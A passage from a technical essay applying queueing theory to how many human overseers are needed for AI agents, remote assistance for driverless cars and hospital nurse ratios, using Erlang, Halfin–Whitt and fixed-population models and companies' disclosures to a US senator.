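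The approach also works for queues whose servers have to recharge. *Queues with Rechargeable Servers* (2026) uses simulation to find the smallest staff that meets various targets. It compares these minimums with a fluid approximation, which treats the work as a steady flow and ignores chance, and a diffusion approximation, which adds random variation as the Halfin–Whitt limit does. For limits on the share of requesters who give up, the diffusion approximation was within one server of the simulated minimum, while the fluid approximation gave only a lower bound. For limits on delay, the diffusion approximation was consistently closer to the minimum than the fluid one.

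## Bursts, batches and very long jobs

The square root in the staffing rule comes from the unlimited-server system, where the number of requests in progress has variance R if requests arrive independently of each other. If they come in bursts the variance is larger, and a margin of β√R amounts to fewer than β standard deviations. The usual repair is to write the variance as zR and staff at

s = R + β√(zR),

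where z is the variance-to-mean ratio of the number of busy servers in the unlimited-server system. Telephone engineers call z the peakedness of the traffic. They describe a stream of calls by its mean and its peakedness because, as van Doorn explains in a paper first presented at a 1983 teletraffic congress, the full distribution of busy lines is too unwieldy to use.

If z stays constant as the team grows, the margin still grows with √R, and only the number multiplying √R changes. If z grows with the team, a square-root margin is eventually too small.

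### The formula for z

The unit of time here is the mean answering time. H(x) is the share of answers that take longer than x, and v is the variance-to-mean ratio of the number of requests that arrive in a short period. The numbers of requests in different periods are assumed to be independent.

Consider the requests that arrived in one such period, x answering times ago. If their number has mean m and variance vm, and each is still in progress with probability H, then the number still in progress has mean mH and variance

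mH(1 − H) + vmH² = m[H + (v − 1)H²].

The mean answering time is 1, so H adds up to 1 over all past periods. The total variance is therefore zR with

z = 1 + (v − 1) × ∫H(x)²dx.

Poisson arrivals have v = 1, so the second term is zero and z is 1 for every distribution of answering times. *Staffing for many-server systems facing non-standard arrival processes* (2020) points out that the number of busy servers is then exactly Poisson with mean R. Longer answers keep servers busy for longer, but at a given load there are fewer requests, and none of them affects when the others arrive.

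The integral is the average time for which two requests that start together are both still in progress. This is half the mean answering time if answering times are exponentially distributed, and the full mean if they are all equal. More variable answering times can therefore reduce the harm from bursty arrivals, because requests in a burst overlap for less time. *Rare-event analysis of mixed Poisson random variables, and applications in staffing* (2017) reports this effect as a surprise in a model where the arrival rate changes at random from period to period. Fixed answering times required many servers, while a very variable distribution with the same mean required relatively few.

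### Requests that arrive in groups

Suppose an AI agent saves up its questions and sends nine at once. If requests arrive in independent groups of b, then v = b, and with exponential answering times

z = (b + 1)/2.

The next table gives the margin for β = 1 and a load of 100.

| Group size | z, exponential answers | Margin | z, fixed answers | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
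| 3 | 2 | 14.1 | 3 | 17.3 |
| 9 | 5 | 22.4 | 9 | 30 |
| 25 | 13 | 36.1 | 25 | 50 |

When requests arrive in groups of nine and answer times are exponentially distributed, the required safety margin more than doubles, although the total work is the same. If the company keeps 110 overseers, they are all busy at once about 55% of the time instead of 24%, and the average wait rises from 8.5 seconds to about 1 minute 40 seconds.

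The corrected rule gives 123 overseers, who are all busy at once about 23% of the time. This restores the probability that a new group finds everyone busy, but not the waits, which still average about 20 seconds because a queue that grows by nine requests at a time gets longer before it clears. Requests near the end of a group also wait more often than those at the front, since earlier requests in the group may take the last free overseers.

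When group sizes vary, v is the mean of the squared size divided by the mean size, so the average size alone is a poor guide. Suppose nine agents out of ten send one request each and the tenth sends 41. The average is five and z is 17.4, whereas z would be 3 if every group had exactly five requests. A manager who knows only the average group size could easily choose less than half the margin needed.

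### When the groups grow with the system

A remote support centre for driverless cars may get much larger groups. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2020) studies a scheme in which a car that cannot reliably predict what lies ahead sends a description of its situation to the centre. Software there simulates many ways the scene could develop, and people choose or draw a path for each one before the car arrives, so one car's difficulty creates a batch of tasks. Larger batches are safer because they cover more possible futures and let several people check the same one. A company therefore has reason to make them as large as it can afford.

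Suppose difficulties occur at a fixed rate of ten per mean answering time, and each produces a batch of tasks. With batches of 10 tasks, the load is 100 and the standard deviation of the number in progress is 23. Increasing the batch size to 1,000 raises the load to 10,000 and the standard deviation to 2,237. The standard deviation grows almost as much as the load because the number of independent events stays the same while each one gets bigger. In the formula, z is about half the batch size and R is ten times that size, so √(zR) grows roughly in proportion to R.

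Daw and colleagues therefore take a different limit. They let the batch size n and the staff grow together, with c people for every task in a typical batch, and divide the number of tasks present by n. The result approaches a storage process, a model first used for the water level behind a dam. Unlike the Halfin–Whitt diffusion, which never jumps, this process jumps whenever a car needs help and falls smoothly in between. With hundreds of tasks in progress, the share that people will finish in the next minute is almost certain, so the only randomness left is in when the cars need help and how large the batches are.

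With exponential answering times, the level falls at rate c while everyone is busy. Once it is below c, it falls in proportion to what remains. Its long-run density f follows from a balance much like the one behind the Erlang formulas:

min(x, c) × f(x) = r × ∫₀ˣ P(M > x − y) f(y) dy.

Here r is the number of difficulties per mean answering time and M is the size of a jump. The left side is the rate at which the level falls past x, and the right side is the rate at which jumps carry it up past x. The planner raises c until the level exceeds c rarely enough, then hires cn people. Doubling the batch size therefore exactly doubles the staff, while doubling the number of cars less than doubles it because the cars' difficulties are independent.

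Daw and colleagues compared such a centre with the practice of putting a safety driver in every car. In the 2018 California reports they used, GM Cruise's test cars drove an average of 5,205 miles between disengagements (moments when the car stops driving itself) and Waymo's drove 11,154. For New York taxis with Cruise's disengagement rate, they assumed that a task takes one minute on average and that the centre may be over capacity 0.1% of the time. With a fleet of 1,000 taxis, the centre needed no more than one person per car, even when tasks came in batches of 500. With larger fleets, it needed fewer people than cars.

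This result is weaker for the smaller fleets than it may seem. On these assumptions, 1,000 taxis have about two disengagements an hour, so with batches of 500 the average load is about 16 people. But the model calls for about 1,000 people, nearly all of them idle, because each batch arrives at once. The ordinary rule with the same target would give a team of about 30, who would need more than a quarter of an hour to work through one batch. The large team is needed almost entirely because each disengagement is put to 500 people at once. If one person could handle each disengagement alone, two people would be enough for the whole fleet, according to the Erlang C formula.

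The case for a remote centre is stronger for a whole city. If every vehicle in the New York area were driverless and needed help at Waymo's rate, the peak hour would require 27.1 people for each task in a batch, or about 13,550 people if tasks came in batches of 500. They would be busy 87% of the time. At an average speed of 30 miles an hour, about half a million cars would be moving at once during that hour. Phoenix has a third of New York's mileage and would need 10.9 people per task, 40% as many as New York.

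All of this is now out of date, since it uses test data from 2018 and a guess about how long tasks take. A later section gives Waymo's actual staffing. The warning about batches still holds. Daw and colleagues show that a planner who treats a batch of n as n separate arrivals will always hire too few people. They also caution against using the corrected rule with z when events are rare, because it still relies on the bell curve. As the cars improve, they need help less often, so the bell curve describes the load less well.

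Tasks from the same scene may also take similar lengths of time. Daw and colleagues simulated several forms of this dependence with batches of 1,000. The queue changed most when tasks copied the first task's duration or the average of the earlier ones, and less when each copied only the task before it. If one hard scene makes every task in its batch slow, the queue no longer drains smoothly as it does in the model.

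### Answering times that are not exponential

If arrivals are Poisson, the unlimited-server argument supports a square-root margin for any distribution of answering times. This is much harder to prove for a real queue, where staff are limited, if answering times are not exponential, because predictions then also depend on how much longer each current answer will take.

Gamarnik and Momčilović dealt with this by grouping the answers in progress by the time each has left and counting each group. If answers take a whole number of minutes, up to 30, their limit includes 31 quantities instead of one. These are the queue length and the number of answers in each of the 30 groups.

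The method of Reed (2009), in *The G/GI/N queue in the Halfin-Whitt regime*, works for any distribution with a finite mean. As before, let X be the distance of the number present from s, in units of √s. Let U be the random variation in the unlimited-server system, in the same units, and F(u) the share of answers that take at most u. Some time after the start, Reed's limit satisfies

X(t) = U(t) − β + ∫₀ᵗ X⁺(t − u) dF(u),

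where X⁺ equals X when there is a queue and 0 otherwise. The integral counts requests that would already have left an unlimited-server system but are still present because they had to wait.

The limit is hard to compute because, in this equation, the number of people present now depends on the length of the queue at every earlier moment. When answer times are exponentially distributed, the equation reduces to the Halfin–Whitt diffusion. For most other distributions, g(β) has no simple counterpart, and simulation is the practical choice.

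Reed's theorem describes the queue over a fixed stretch of time. Gamarnik and Goldberg (2011), in *Steady-state GI/GI/n queue in the Halfin-Whitt regime*, proved that the long-run queue also stays on the scale of √s under mild conditions, mainly that the gaps between arrivals and the answering times have slightly more than a finite variance. They did not prove that the scaled queue settles on a single distribution as the team grows, but others later did under stronger conditions. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues use the term "universality" to mean that a wide range of models keep the delay probability strictly between 0 and 1 when the margin follows a square root.

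The answering times do affect how long the queues get. Gamarnik and Goldberg showed that with Poisson arrivals the probability of more than x√s waiting requests falls roughly like

e^(−2βx/(1 + c²)),

where c is the standard deviation of answering times divided by their mean. For other arrivals they proved an upper bound of the same form, with the corresponding measure for the gaps in place of the 1. In a team of 110 with a load of 100, long queues become 2.7 times less likely for about every 10 extra requests if answers are exponential (c = 1). It takes only about 5 extra requests if all answers are equally long, and about 25 if c is 2.

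So variable answering times break up bursts of arrivals, which lowers z, but they also make a queue slower to clear once it has formed. Poisson arrivals have no bursts to break up, so only the second effect remains.

### Very long jobs and very long silences

Rare, very long jobs can make the variance of answering times infinite. This happens when the probability that an answer lasts longer than x shrinks in proportion to 1/x^α, with α between 1 and 2. If α is 1.5, answers longer than 10x are about 32 times as rare as answers longer than x. The mean is still finite, so R is still defined.

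Li and Goldberg (2017), in *Heavy-tailed queues in the Halfin-Whitt regime*, proved that the long-run queue still stays on the scale of √s, provided that the gaps between arrivals have a finite variance. A square-root margin is therefore still the right size. But the probability of more than x√s waiting requests now falls only like

e^(−Cx^(α−1)),

where C is a constant. With α = 1.5 the exponent grows with √x. Suppose a certain queue length has a one-in-a-hundred chance. If only the exponents mattered, a queue four times as long would have a chance of one in a hundred million with ordinary answering times, but one in ten thousand with these. When long jobs tie up more servers than usual, they do so for a long time, so one slow hour tends to follow another.

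A larger β helps, since doubling it multiplies C by about 2.8 when α = 1.5. But Li and Goldberg's results are of little use for choosing the number of overseers, because their explicit bound for a team of a given size contains the factor 10¹⁰⁰. A manager who expects a few jobs to last for days would do better to simulate the queue or move those jobs to a separate team, as in the earlier example of questions stuck behind investigations.

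Infinite variance in the gaps between arrivals is worse. If requests sometimes stop for extremely long periods, they must come faster than average the rest of the time. Earlier work on fixed answering times found that the queue with s servers is then on the scale of s^(1/α), and Li and Goldberg extended this to general answering times. The margin has to grow at the same rate. With α = 1.5 and 10,000 servers, this scale is 464 requests, instead of the 100 given by the square root.

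The combined stream of questions from 1,000 agents stops only if all of them stop asking at the same time, so an agent that sometimes works for days without asking anything does not create such a gap. Gaps this long would suggest that something is affecting all the agents.

### Requests with a common cause

The square-root rule can still hold when requests share an influence, if that influence is mild enough. Sun and Liu (2020), in *Staffing many-server queues with autoregressive inputs*, modelled an arrival rate that varies at random but tends to return to its average, and gave the example of a power cut that sets off a burst of emergency calls. In one of their examples, 100 requests arrive per mean answering time on average, the rate typically differs from this by about 14, and a deviation fades over roughly one answering time. The unlimited-server calculation then gives a z of 2, so the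 margin should be 41% larger. In this model, the typical deviation of the rate grows only with the square root of its average, so z stays constant as the system grows.

Calls to real centres may vary more than Poisson arrivals would. Hong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Staffing under Taylor's Law*, examined calls to New York City's 311 line in ten-minute periods over 96 weekdays in 2017. The variance of the number of calls grew as the mean to the power 1.21, compared with a power of 1 for Poisson arrivals. Under their staffing rule, the margin then grows as R to the power 0.605, so a hundredfold increase in load raises the margin about 16-fold instead of tenfold. This is only indirect evidence about what happens as a centre grows, since it compares quiet and busy times of day at one centre. Some of the variance may also come from differences between weekdays, which a forecast could remove.

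For AI agents that are copies of one model, the most important assumption is that they ask for help independently. A faulty update or a change to a website they all use can stop many of them at once. If 5% of agents ask for help as a result, 1,000 agents send 50 requests and 100,000 send 5,000, so the surge grows in proportion to the load. Milder shared causes that raise or lower every agent's rate of asking also produce swings proportional to the load. Hong and colleagues model this by multiplying the average rate by a random factor G with mean 1, which makes the variance R + R²Var(G). *Robust heavy-traffic approximations for service systems facing overdispersed demand* (2015) gives the variance of demand in one period as the same sum, the mean of the rate plus its variance. If G typically varies by 10%, the standard deviation is 14 at a load of 100, not much more than the 10 that the basic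 rule assumes. At a load of 10,000 it is 1,005 instead of 100, and at a load of a million it is about 100,000 instead of 1,000. Covering one standard deviation at these three loads would take a β of 1.4, 10 and 100, so no fixed multiple of √R is enough.

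## Staffing for a fixed population that stops while it waits

The models so far assume that requests arrive at the same average rate however many are already waiting. This is reasonable for a call centre with millions of possible callers, but less so for 1,000 AI agents that each stop and wait for an answer. A waiting agent sends no new requests, so the arrival rate falls as the queue grows.

Queueing theorists first studied this problem for machines that break down and wait for a repairer. Mathijsen cites Iglehart's 1965 paper on diffusion approximations for the repair problem. In *Dimensioning Large-Scale Membership Services*, de Véricourt and Jennings (2008) worked out the form of square-root staffing for a team that serves a fixed group of clients.

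### Working, asking and working again

Each of n agents works for a while, asks for help, waits if every overseer is busy, gets its answer and goes back to work. Working times and answering times are both exponential. Suppose the 1,000 agents work for 54 minutes on average between answers and each answer takes six minutes. An agent that never had to wait would then spend

p = 6 / (54 + 6) = 0.1

of its time being helped. This share is the help fraction.

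If every agent had its own overseer, no agent would wait, and at a random moment each would be getting help with probability p, independently of the others. The number getting help would then follow a binomial distribution with mean np and variance np(1 − p). In the example, the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 9.5, slightly less than the Poisson value of 10, because an agent already getting help can't ask again.

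For a given p, the standard deviation is a multiple of √n, so the staffing rule becomes

s = pn + b√n.

This is the square-root rule with its coefficient rescaled, since pn is the load R and b equals β√p. With 110 overseers, β is 1 and b is 0.316.

Here b can also be zero or negative, because the queue can never hold more than n − s requests. In the first section, 100 overseers with a load of exactly 100 had a queue that never settled. If the requests come from 1,000 agents that stop while they wait, the same team has an average of 18 requests waiting and a mean wait of 66 seconds.

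### Deriving the delay probability

Measure time in mean answering times. A working agent then asks for help at rate p/(1 − p), which is 1/9 in the example. When k agents need help, the other n − k are working, so steps up and down balance if

(n − k) × p/(1 − p) × πₖ = (number of servers busy at k + 1) × πₖ₊₁.

For k ≤ s, the solution is proportional to the binomial probabilities P(X = k), where X has n trials and success probability p. The states with a free overseer have a combined weight of P(X ≤ s − 1), and the state with every overseer busy and nobody waiting has weight P(X = s).

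Beyond that point it is easier to count the agents that are still working. The busy team sends s agents back to work per unit of time, and each works for (1 − p)/p units on average. The working agents therefore behave like requests in an unlimited-server system, and their number follows a Poisson distribution with mean s(1 − p)/p, cut off at n − s. If Y is a Poisson variable with that mean, the states with every overseer busy have a combined weight of

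P(X = s) × P(Y ≤ n − s) / P(Y = n − s).

The share of time that every overseer is busy is thus 1/(1 + Q), where

Q = [P(X ≤ s − 1) / P(Y ≤ n − s)] × [P(Y = n − s) / P(X = s)].

The central limit theorem gives the limit of the first bracket. Its numerator approaches Φ(b/√(p(1 − p))). Since n − s lies about b/(p√(1 − p)) standard deviations below the mean of Y, the denominator approaches Φ(−b/(p√(1 − p))).

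The second bracket compares two single-point probabilities, each of which is about the height of a bell curve divided by its standard deviation. The standard deviations are √(np(1 − p)) for X and about √(n(1 − p)) for Y, which leaves a factor of √p. The bell curves have exponents −b²/(2p²(1 − p)) for Y and −b²/(2p(1 − p)) for X. Subtracting the second from the first gives −b²/(2p²). The delay probability therefore approaches

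1 / (1 + √p · exp(−b²/(2p²)) · Φ(b/√(p(1 − p))) / Φ(−b/(p√(1 − p)))).

De Véricourt and Jennings use the same two distributions but get the factor √p · exp(−b²/(2p²)) from Stirling's formula. A copy of their proof at the end of the seminar slides *Nurse-to-Patient Ratios in Hospital staffing* mistakenly has b²/p² in the exponent. The missing 2 comes from the second term in the series for the logarithm. Without it, the formula would give a 97% share of requests waiting with the team of 110.

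The derivation gives the share of time that all overseers are busy. For a small population, this is larger than the share of requests that wait, because an agent about to ask is not in the queue and so finds the system as it would be with n − 1 agents. With ten agents and two overseers, both overseers are busy 31% of the time, but only 26% of requests wait. De Véricourt and Jennings prove that this difference disappears as n grows.

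### The thousand agents again

For 1,000 agents and 110 overseers, √p is 0.316, the exponential is e⁻⁵ or 0.0067, and the two values of Φ are 0.854 and 0.00043. These values give Q = 4.24, so the limit is 1/5.24, or 19%, compared with 22% for the ordinary limit, g(1). The exact values are 20.0% for the fixed population and 23.7% from the Erlang C formula.

The fixed population has fewer delays mainly because surges clear faster. When 130 agents need help, the other 870 send about 97 requests per answering time instead of 100. The team finishes 110 in that time, so the surge shrinks at a rate of about 13 requests per answering time instead of 10. The effect is stronger for longer queues.

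Because these agents stop while they wait, they need about one fewer overseer than the Erlang C formula gives. With 109 overseers, 23.8% of the agents' requests wait, almost the same share as the formula gives for 110. A planner who uses the formula for such agents will therefore overstaff slightly.

The two formulas agree when p is small. Put b = β√p and let p shrink. The first Φ approaches Φ(β). The argument of the second, −β/√(p(1 − p)), goes to minus infinity, where Φ(−z) is close to φ(z)/z. With z = β/√(p(1 − p)), the exponent in φ(z) is

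−β²/(2p(1 − p)) = −β²/(2p) − β²/(2(1 − p)).

Its first part cancels the exponential in the formula, and its second part becomes the exponent of φ(β). The product √p × z approaches β, leaving 1/(1 + βΦ(β)/φ(β)), which is g(β). This cancellation would fail with the exponent in the slides.

With β = 1, the limit is 22.0% for p = 1%, 19.1% for p = 10% and 8.7% for p = 50%. De Véricourt and Jennings prove that it is always below the ordinary limit for the same load. The ordinary rules can therefore overstaff badly when clients need help most of the time. In one of their cost comparisons, 200 clients needed service 90% of the time and the ratio of waiting cost to staffing cost was ten. The cost rule for ordinary queues gave 17 servers too many, while the rule for a fixed population gave the optimal number.

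### Agents per overseer

The next table keeps β at 1 and rounds the team size to the nearest whole number. Agents again work for 54 minutes between answers, and each answer takes six minutes.

| Agents | Overseers | Agents per overseer | Requests that wait | Same, from Erlang C | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 5.0 | 25.8% | 33.3% | 70 s |
| 100 | 13 | 7.7 | 23.7% | 28.5% | 22 s |
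| 1,000 | 110 | 9.1 | 20.0% | 23.7% | 5.6 s |
| 10,000 | 1,032 | 9.7 | 19.0% | 22.3% | 1.7 s |
| 100,000 | 10,100 | 9.9 | 19.2% | 22.5% | 0.5 s |

The number of agents per overseer is

n/s = 1 / (p + b/√n),

which rises towards 1/p = 10 as n grows. It can't go beyond that without long waits, because each agent needs a tenth of somebody's time. Growing from 1,000 agents to 100,000 makes the team 92 times as large. Doubling from 1,000 to 2,000 takes the team from 110 to 214, an increase of 95%.

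So the number of overseers grows almost in proportion to the number of agents. A larger operation saves staff only on the margin, which is just ten people in a team of 110. If p is 10%, growing won't get a company to 50 agents per overseer, or to a similar number of vehicles per remote assistant.

Lowering p helps far more. If the agents worked for 114 minutes between answers instead of 54, p would be 5% and the ceiling would be 20. A thousand agents would then need about 57 overseers, or one for every 17.5 agents. Shortening answers from six minutes to three while agents still work for 54 has almost the same effect.

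The last rows of the table also depend on agents asking for help independently. If a shared cause makes the whole load swing by 10%, as in the previous section, covering one standard deviation takes about 11,000 overseers for 100,000 agents. Each overseer then covers 9.1 agents, no more than in the team of 110 with independent requests.

### Fixed ratios in hospitals

The best-known use of this model is in hospitals, where patients take the place of agents and nurses take the place of overseers. A 1999 California law, AB 394, requires a minimum number of nurses per patient. For general medical and surgical wards, the minimum was originally one nurse to six patients. The American Nurses Association's *Staffing Legislation Landscape Report* gives it as one to five, with one to two in intensive care. *Nurse-to-patient ratios in hospital staffing* (De Véricourt and Jennings, 2008) concludes that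 such a ratio can't give patients the same service in units of different sizes.

If patients need a nurse a quarter of the time and the rule is one nurse for every three patients, the exact formula for a fixed population gives the following results.

| Patients | Nurses at one to three | Requests that wait | Nurses needed to keep waits to 20% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 41% | 3 |
| 12 | 4 | 33% | 5 |
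| 30 | 10 | 19% | 10 |
| 60 | 20 | 9% | 19 |

As units get larger, a ratio makes the margin grow faster than the surges, so a ratio that suits a unit of 30 gives smaller units too few nurses and larger ones too many. According to the slides, the mismatch gets worse as the target gets stricter. A ratio of one to four would be worse because it matches the load with no margin, so about two-thirds of requests would wait even in a very large unit.

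In real wards the number of patients varies, and admissions and discharges also take up nurses' time. Yankovic and Green (2011) included both in *Identifying Good Nursing Levels*. In their main example, each patient asks for a nurse 0.4 times an hour and a request takes 15 minutes. Without admissions and discharges, p is about 9%, close to the value for the AI agents. At a nominal bed occupancy of 85%, keeping delays to 5% of requests takes 5 nurses for 20 beds, 7 for 40 and 10 for 60. The 20-bed unit therefore needs one nurse for every four beds, while the 60-bed unit needs one for every six.

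A single ratio ignores the request rate as well as the unit's size. Raising the rate from 0.4 to 0.45 requests an hour added one nurse to the 40-bed unit. A ratio of one nurse to six patients may therefore provide too few nurses for a small surgical ward with short stays and more than a large general ward needs at night. Yankovic and Green estimate that one unnecessary nurse on a 12-hour shift costs a unit $300,000 a year.

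When they checked their model against a more detailed simulation of 216 cases, the model's staffing levels missed the delay target by more than a tenth in only five. In simulations, the rule from De Véricourt and Jennings's *Nurse Staffing in Medical Units* (2011) also held up with other distributions of service time and with a mix of more and less needy patients. So the case against a uniform ratio is strong as far as waiting is concerned.

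Ratios are also easier to check. An inspector can count nurses and patients, whereas a limit on delays is hard to check over a single shift because the share of requests that wait varies so much by chance. California still relies on ratios. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the state extended them to acute psychiatric hospitals in June 2026, and that a separate bill, SB 596, treats each day of noncompliance as a new violation. A limit on the probability of delay would be difficult to enforce day by day.

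A ratio also limits how much work each nurse has to do. The size-dependent rule gives patients similar waits in small and large units, but it keeps nurses in large units busier. In the table above, the three nurses needed for six patients are busy about half the time, while the 19 needed for 60 patients are busy nearly 80% of the time. A nurse in the larger unit might reasonably object to the heavier workload.

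AFT's *Policies to Achieve Hospital Nurse Staffing Adequacy*, a union report, credits California's law with better job satisfaction and less burnout. It cites large studies that found lower mortality, but also studies of falls and pressure ulcers that found no effect. Yankovic and Green cite a 2006 study in which the ratios did not bring the expected benefits. A queueing model can't settle this dispute, since it measures only how long patients wait for a nurse.

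California hospitals must also classify patients by how much care they need, as National Nurses United notes, so the ratio is only a minimum. A company could likewise set a minimum ratio of overseers to AI agents and add extra overseers for small teams. This would prevent understaffing in small teams but not overstaffing in large ones.

### Fewer overseers than the load

If agents can afford to wait, a fixed population can manage with fewer overseers than the load. Suppose the overseers are always busy and every request waits for a time T. With a mean answering time of τ, the team finishes s/τ answers per unit of time. An agent's full cycle of working, waiting and being helped lasts τ/p + T. Little's law, applied to all n agents, gives

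n = (s/τ) × (τ/p + T), so s = pn / (1 + pT/τ).

The number of agents per overseer is then 1/p + T/τ. Each additional answering time spent waiting raises it by one.

| Mean wait | Overseers for 1,000 agents | Agents per overseer | Agents working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 min | 90.9 | 11 | 818 |
| 30 min | 66.7 | 15 | 600 |
| 1 h | 50 | 20 | 450 |

In the first section, 90 overseers fell behind by 100 requests every hour. If agents stop while they wait, the queue instead settles at about 100 requests and the mean wait at 6 minutes 40 seconds. The formula ignores random variation, so it is less accurate when the number of overseers is close to the load. With 100 overseers, it gives a mean wait of zero, but the true mean is 66 seconds.

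Once the team is clearly below the load, removing one more overseer adds ten agents to the queue, nine of which would otherwise be working. This saves money only if an hour of an overseer's time costs more than about ten hours of agents' waiting. That may be true if the agents are cheap and nobody needs their work soon, in which case a company might sensibly let them queue.

If T is a limit and not an average, the team needs a margin again, because about half of all requests would otherwise wait longer than T. To hold that share to ε, the slides add a multiple of √n:

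s = pn/(1 + pT/τ) + z × p × √((1 − p + pT/τ)/(1 + pT/τ)³) × √n.

Here z is the number of standard deviations that leaves a share ε in the upper tail of the bell curve, or 1.28 for 10%. If at most 10% of requests may wait longer than six minutes, the formula gives 90.9 + 3.5, so the team needs 95 overseers. De Véricourt and Jennings call staffing below the load in this way a kind of "super" pooling.

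*Dimensioning Large-Scale Membership Services* extends the model to agents that may stop waiting after a while and go back to other work. If agents are willing to wait 54 minutes on average, the same as the mean working time, the queue for a team well below the load is half as long. With 90 overseers, about 50 requests would be waiting instead of 100. However, some questions would never get an answer, which may defeat the purpose of oversight.

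### Requests that return for another answer

An agent's task may need several answers before it is finished. Suppose 250 new tasks start every hour, and after each answer there is a three-in-four chance that the agent will come back with another question about the same task. A task then needs four answers on average. If q is the chance of another question, the load is

R = (new tasks per hour) × (mean answering time) / (1 − q),

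which is 250 × 0.1/0.25, or 100. A planner who counted only new tasks would calculate a load of 25 and hire 30 people. They could give 300 answers an hour to agents that need 1,000.

In *Erlang-R*, Yom-Tov and Mandelbaum (2014) introduced a model of this kind for hospitals. The R in the title stands for "reentrant" customers. If the company can run any number of tasks at once and the arrival rate is steady, only the total load matters, and the Erlang C formula with R = 100 gives the right delay probability. Returns matter more when the arrival rate changes during a task, because today's tasks produce questions later.

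They also matter when the number of agents is limited. Yom-Tov, Sloothaak and van Leeuwaarden (2026), in *The restricted Erlang-R queue*, study a system with s servers and room for n customers, such as a ward with a fixed number of beds. They mention sessions with language models as another example, since memory limits how many can be open at once. The planner now has to choose two numbers:

s = R + β√R and n = R/r + γ√(R/r).

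Here r is the share of a task's duration spent being helped if the task never waits, and γ sets the margin of spare agents just as β sets the margin of overseers. An average task has four six-minute answers separated by three 54-minute working periods, so it lasts 186 minutes and r is 12.9%. About 775 tasks are then in progress on average. With β = γ = 1, the company needs 110 overseers and 803 agents.

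When all the agents are occupied, the company can turn a new task away or let it wait for a free agent. In this example, the company would turn away about 1% of tasks under the first option if waits for overseers are short. Letting tasks wait takes more resources, because every task eventually has to be done and overseers may be idle while tasks wait for an agent. In a hospital example with 40 beds and a target of half of requests delayed, the unit needed four nurses if a full ward sent patients elsewhere, but five if patients waited for a bed. If new tasks were always waiting, every agent would always have one, and the model would become the fixed-population model from the start of this section.

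Adding agents without adding overseers can also slow down the tasks that need the most help. Yom-Tov and colleagues calculated waits for nine servers with a load of 8, in a system where patients wait outside until there is room. Adding places inside always shortened the total wait for patients who needed only a few visits. For those who needed more than about six, it first shortened the total wait and then lengthened it, because they joined the longer queue inside at every visit.

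## How many overseers deployed AI systems use

Waymo's driverless taxis send requests for advice to remote staff when they meet an ambiguous situation. A staff member might check whether the cabin is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle, and the car can accept or reject the advice. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 vehicles. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes about 300 staff if each works 40 hours a week.

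### Working backwards from 70 people

Waymo does not publish its load, but the square-root rule gives the load implied by any assumed β. The numbers below illustrate this calculation and are not estimates of Waymo's real workload.

If β were 1 and all 70 people formed one pool, R + √R would equal 70, so R would be about 62. Staff would be busy 89% of the time, and each vehicle in the fleet would need about 1.2 minutes of help per hour. A fleet ten times larger, with the same need per vehicle, would have a load of 621 and require about 646 people. Keeping the ratio of one person for every 43 vehicles would require 700 people.

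| Assumed β | Load today | Help per vehicle-hour | Staff for 30,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65.9 | 1.3 min | 672 |
| 1 | 62.1 | 1.2 min | 646 |
| 2 | 55.1 | 1.1 min | 598 |
| 3 | 49.0 | 1.0 min | 556 |

A larger β means that more of today's 70 people are margin, which grows more slowly than the load. But some of that margin may be there to cover the loss of a centre, since Waymo has four and moves work to the others if one fails. If three-quarters of the staff had to handle all the work with β = 1, today's load could be only about 46. A tenfold fleet would then need about 638 people, because a reserve against losing a centre grows in proportion to the load.

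The 3,000 vehicles together drive more than four million miles a week. At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, about 1,200 of them would be moving at a typical moment, or 17 for each person on duty. A load of 62 would then mean about three minutes of help per hour of driving.

A load of 62 may be too high. Ryan McNamara (2026), Waymo's head of operations, wrote to US senator Edward Markey that an interaction typically lasts only seconds. If the average were 30 seconds, a load of 62 would mean about 7,450 requests an hour, or one for every three miles driven. That rate is possible, because the cars ask for advice even when they could proceed confidently. But it seems more likely that long jobs take up much of the staff's time, or that the true load is well below 62.

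McNamara also writes that the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before a person answers. In queueing theory, this is called abandonment. The Erlang C formula assumes that every request stays in the queue until a person answers it, so it would overstate Waymo's queue.

The 70 people also do not form one pool. About half work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Only a specialist team in the United States handles collisions, police and towing, and the system sends each request to someone certified for it. This split matters less than the other unknowns. With two separate teams of 35 and β = 1 in each, the total load would be 59 instead of 62 for a single pool, and a tenfold fleet would need about 626 people.

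A real estimate needs the number of requests and the time each one takes. Waymo tracks request rates by city and time of day to plan its staffing, but McNamara declined to disclose those rates or the company's operator-to-vehicle ratios because competitors could use them.

### What the other companies disclosed

Senator Edward J. Markey sent the same questions to seven self-driving vehicle companies in February 2026. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by his office, reports that all seven refused to say how often their remote staff help the vehicles. Waymo was the only company with remote staff overseas, and the only one where a substantial share of remote staff had no US driving licence.

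The senator had also asked how long a vehicle waits before a person begins to help, which is what queueing theory predicts. Most of the answers the report compares are network delays instead. Average one-way delays range from about 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, and the longest worst case is half a second. Network delay affects whether a person sees an up-to-date picture, but it can't be used to judge staffing, because a vehicle with a perfect connection can still wait a minute for someone to become free. Waymo came closest to answering, with an average of "a matter of seconds" from request to advice.

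The letters do show how companies handle a shortage of staff. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, brings in more people, transfers work between centres or makes fewer robotaxis available. Having fewer robotaxis available reduces the load when Zoox cannot add staff quickly. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), if nobody answers one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

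May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, reports that its remote staff work for 6 hours 55 minutes of a shift lasting 8 hours 15 minutes. If a staffing formula requires ten people at their desks, a company with this shift pattern needs twelve on shift.

Motional reported that about 90% of its vehicles' remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and that the share fell to about 6% after it improved the software. Because these figures are shares of interactions, they don't show how far the total fell, but the people who handle the interactions are clearly doing different work from four years ago.

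Axios reports that Senator Markey has asked the federal road-safety agency to investigate and is working on legislation (*Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*).

### Should the law set a ratio?

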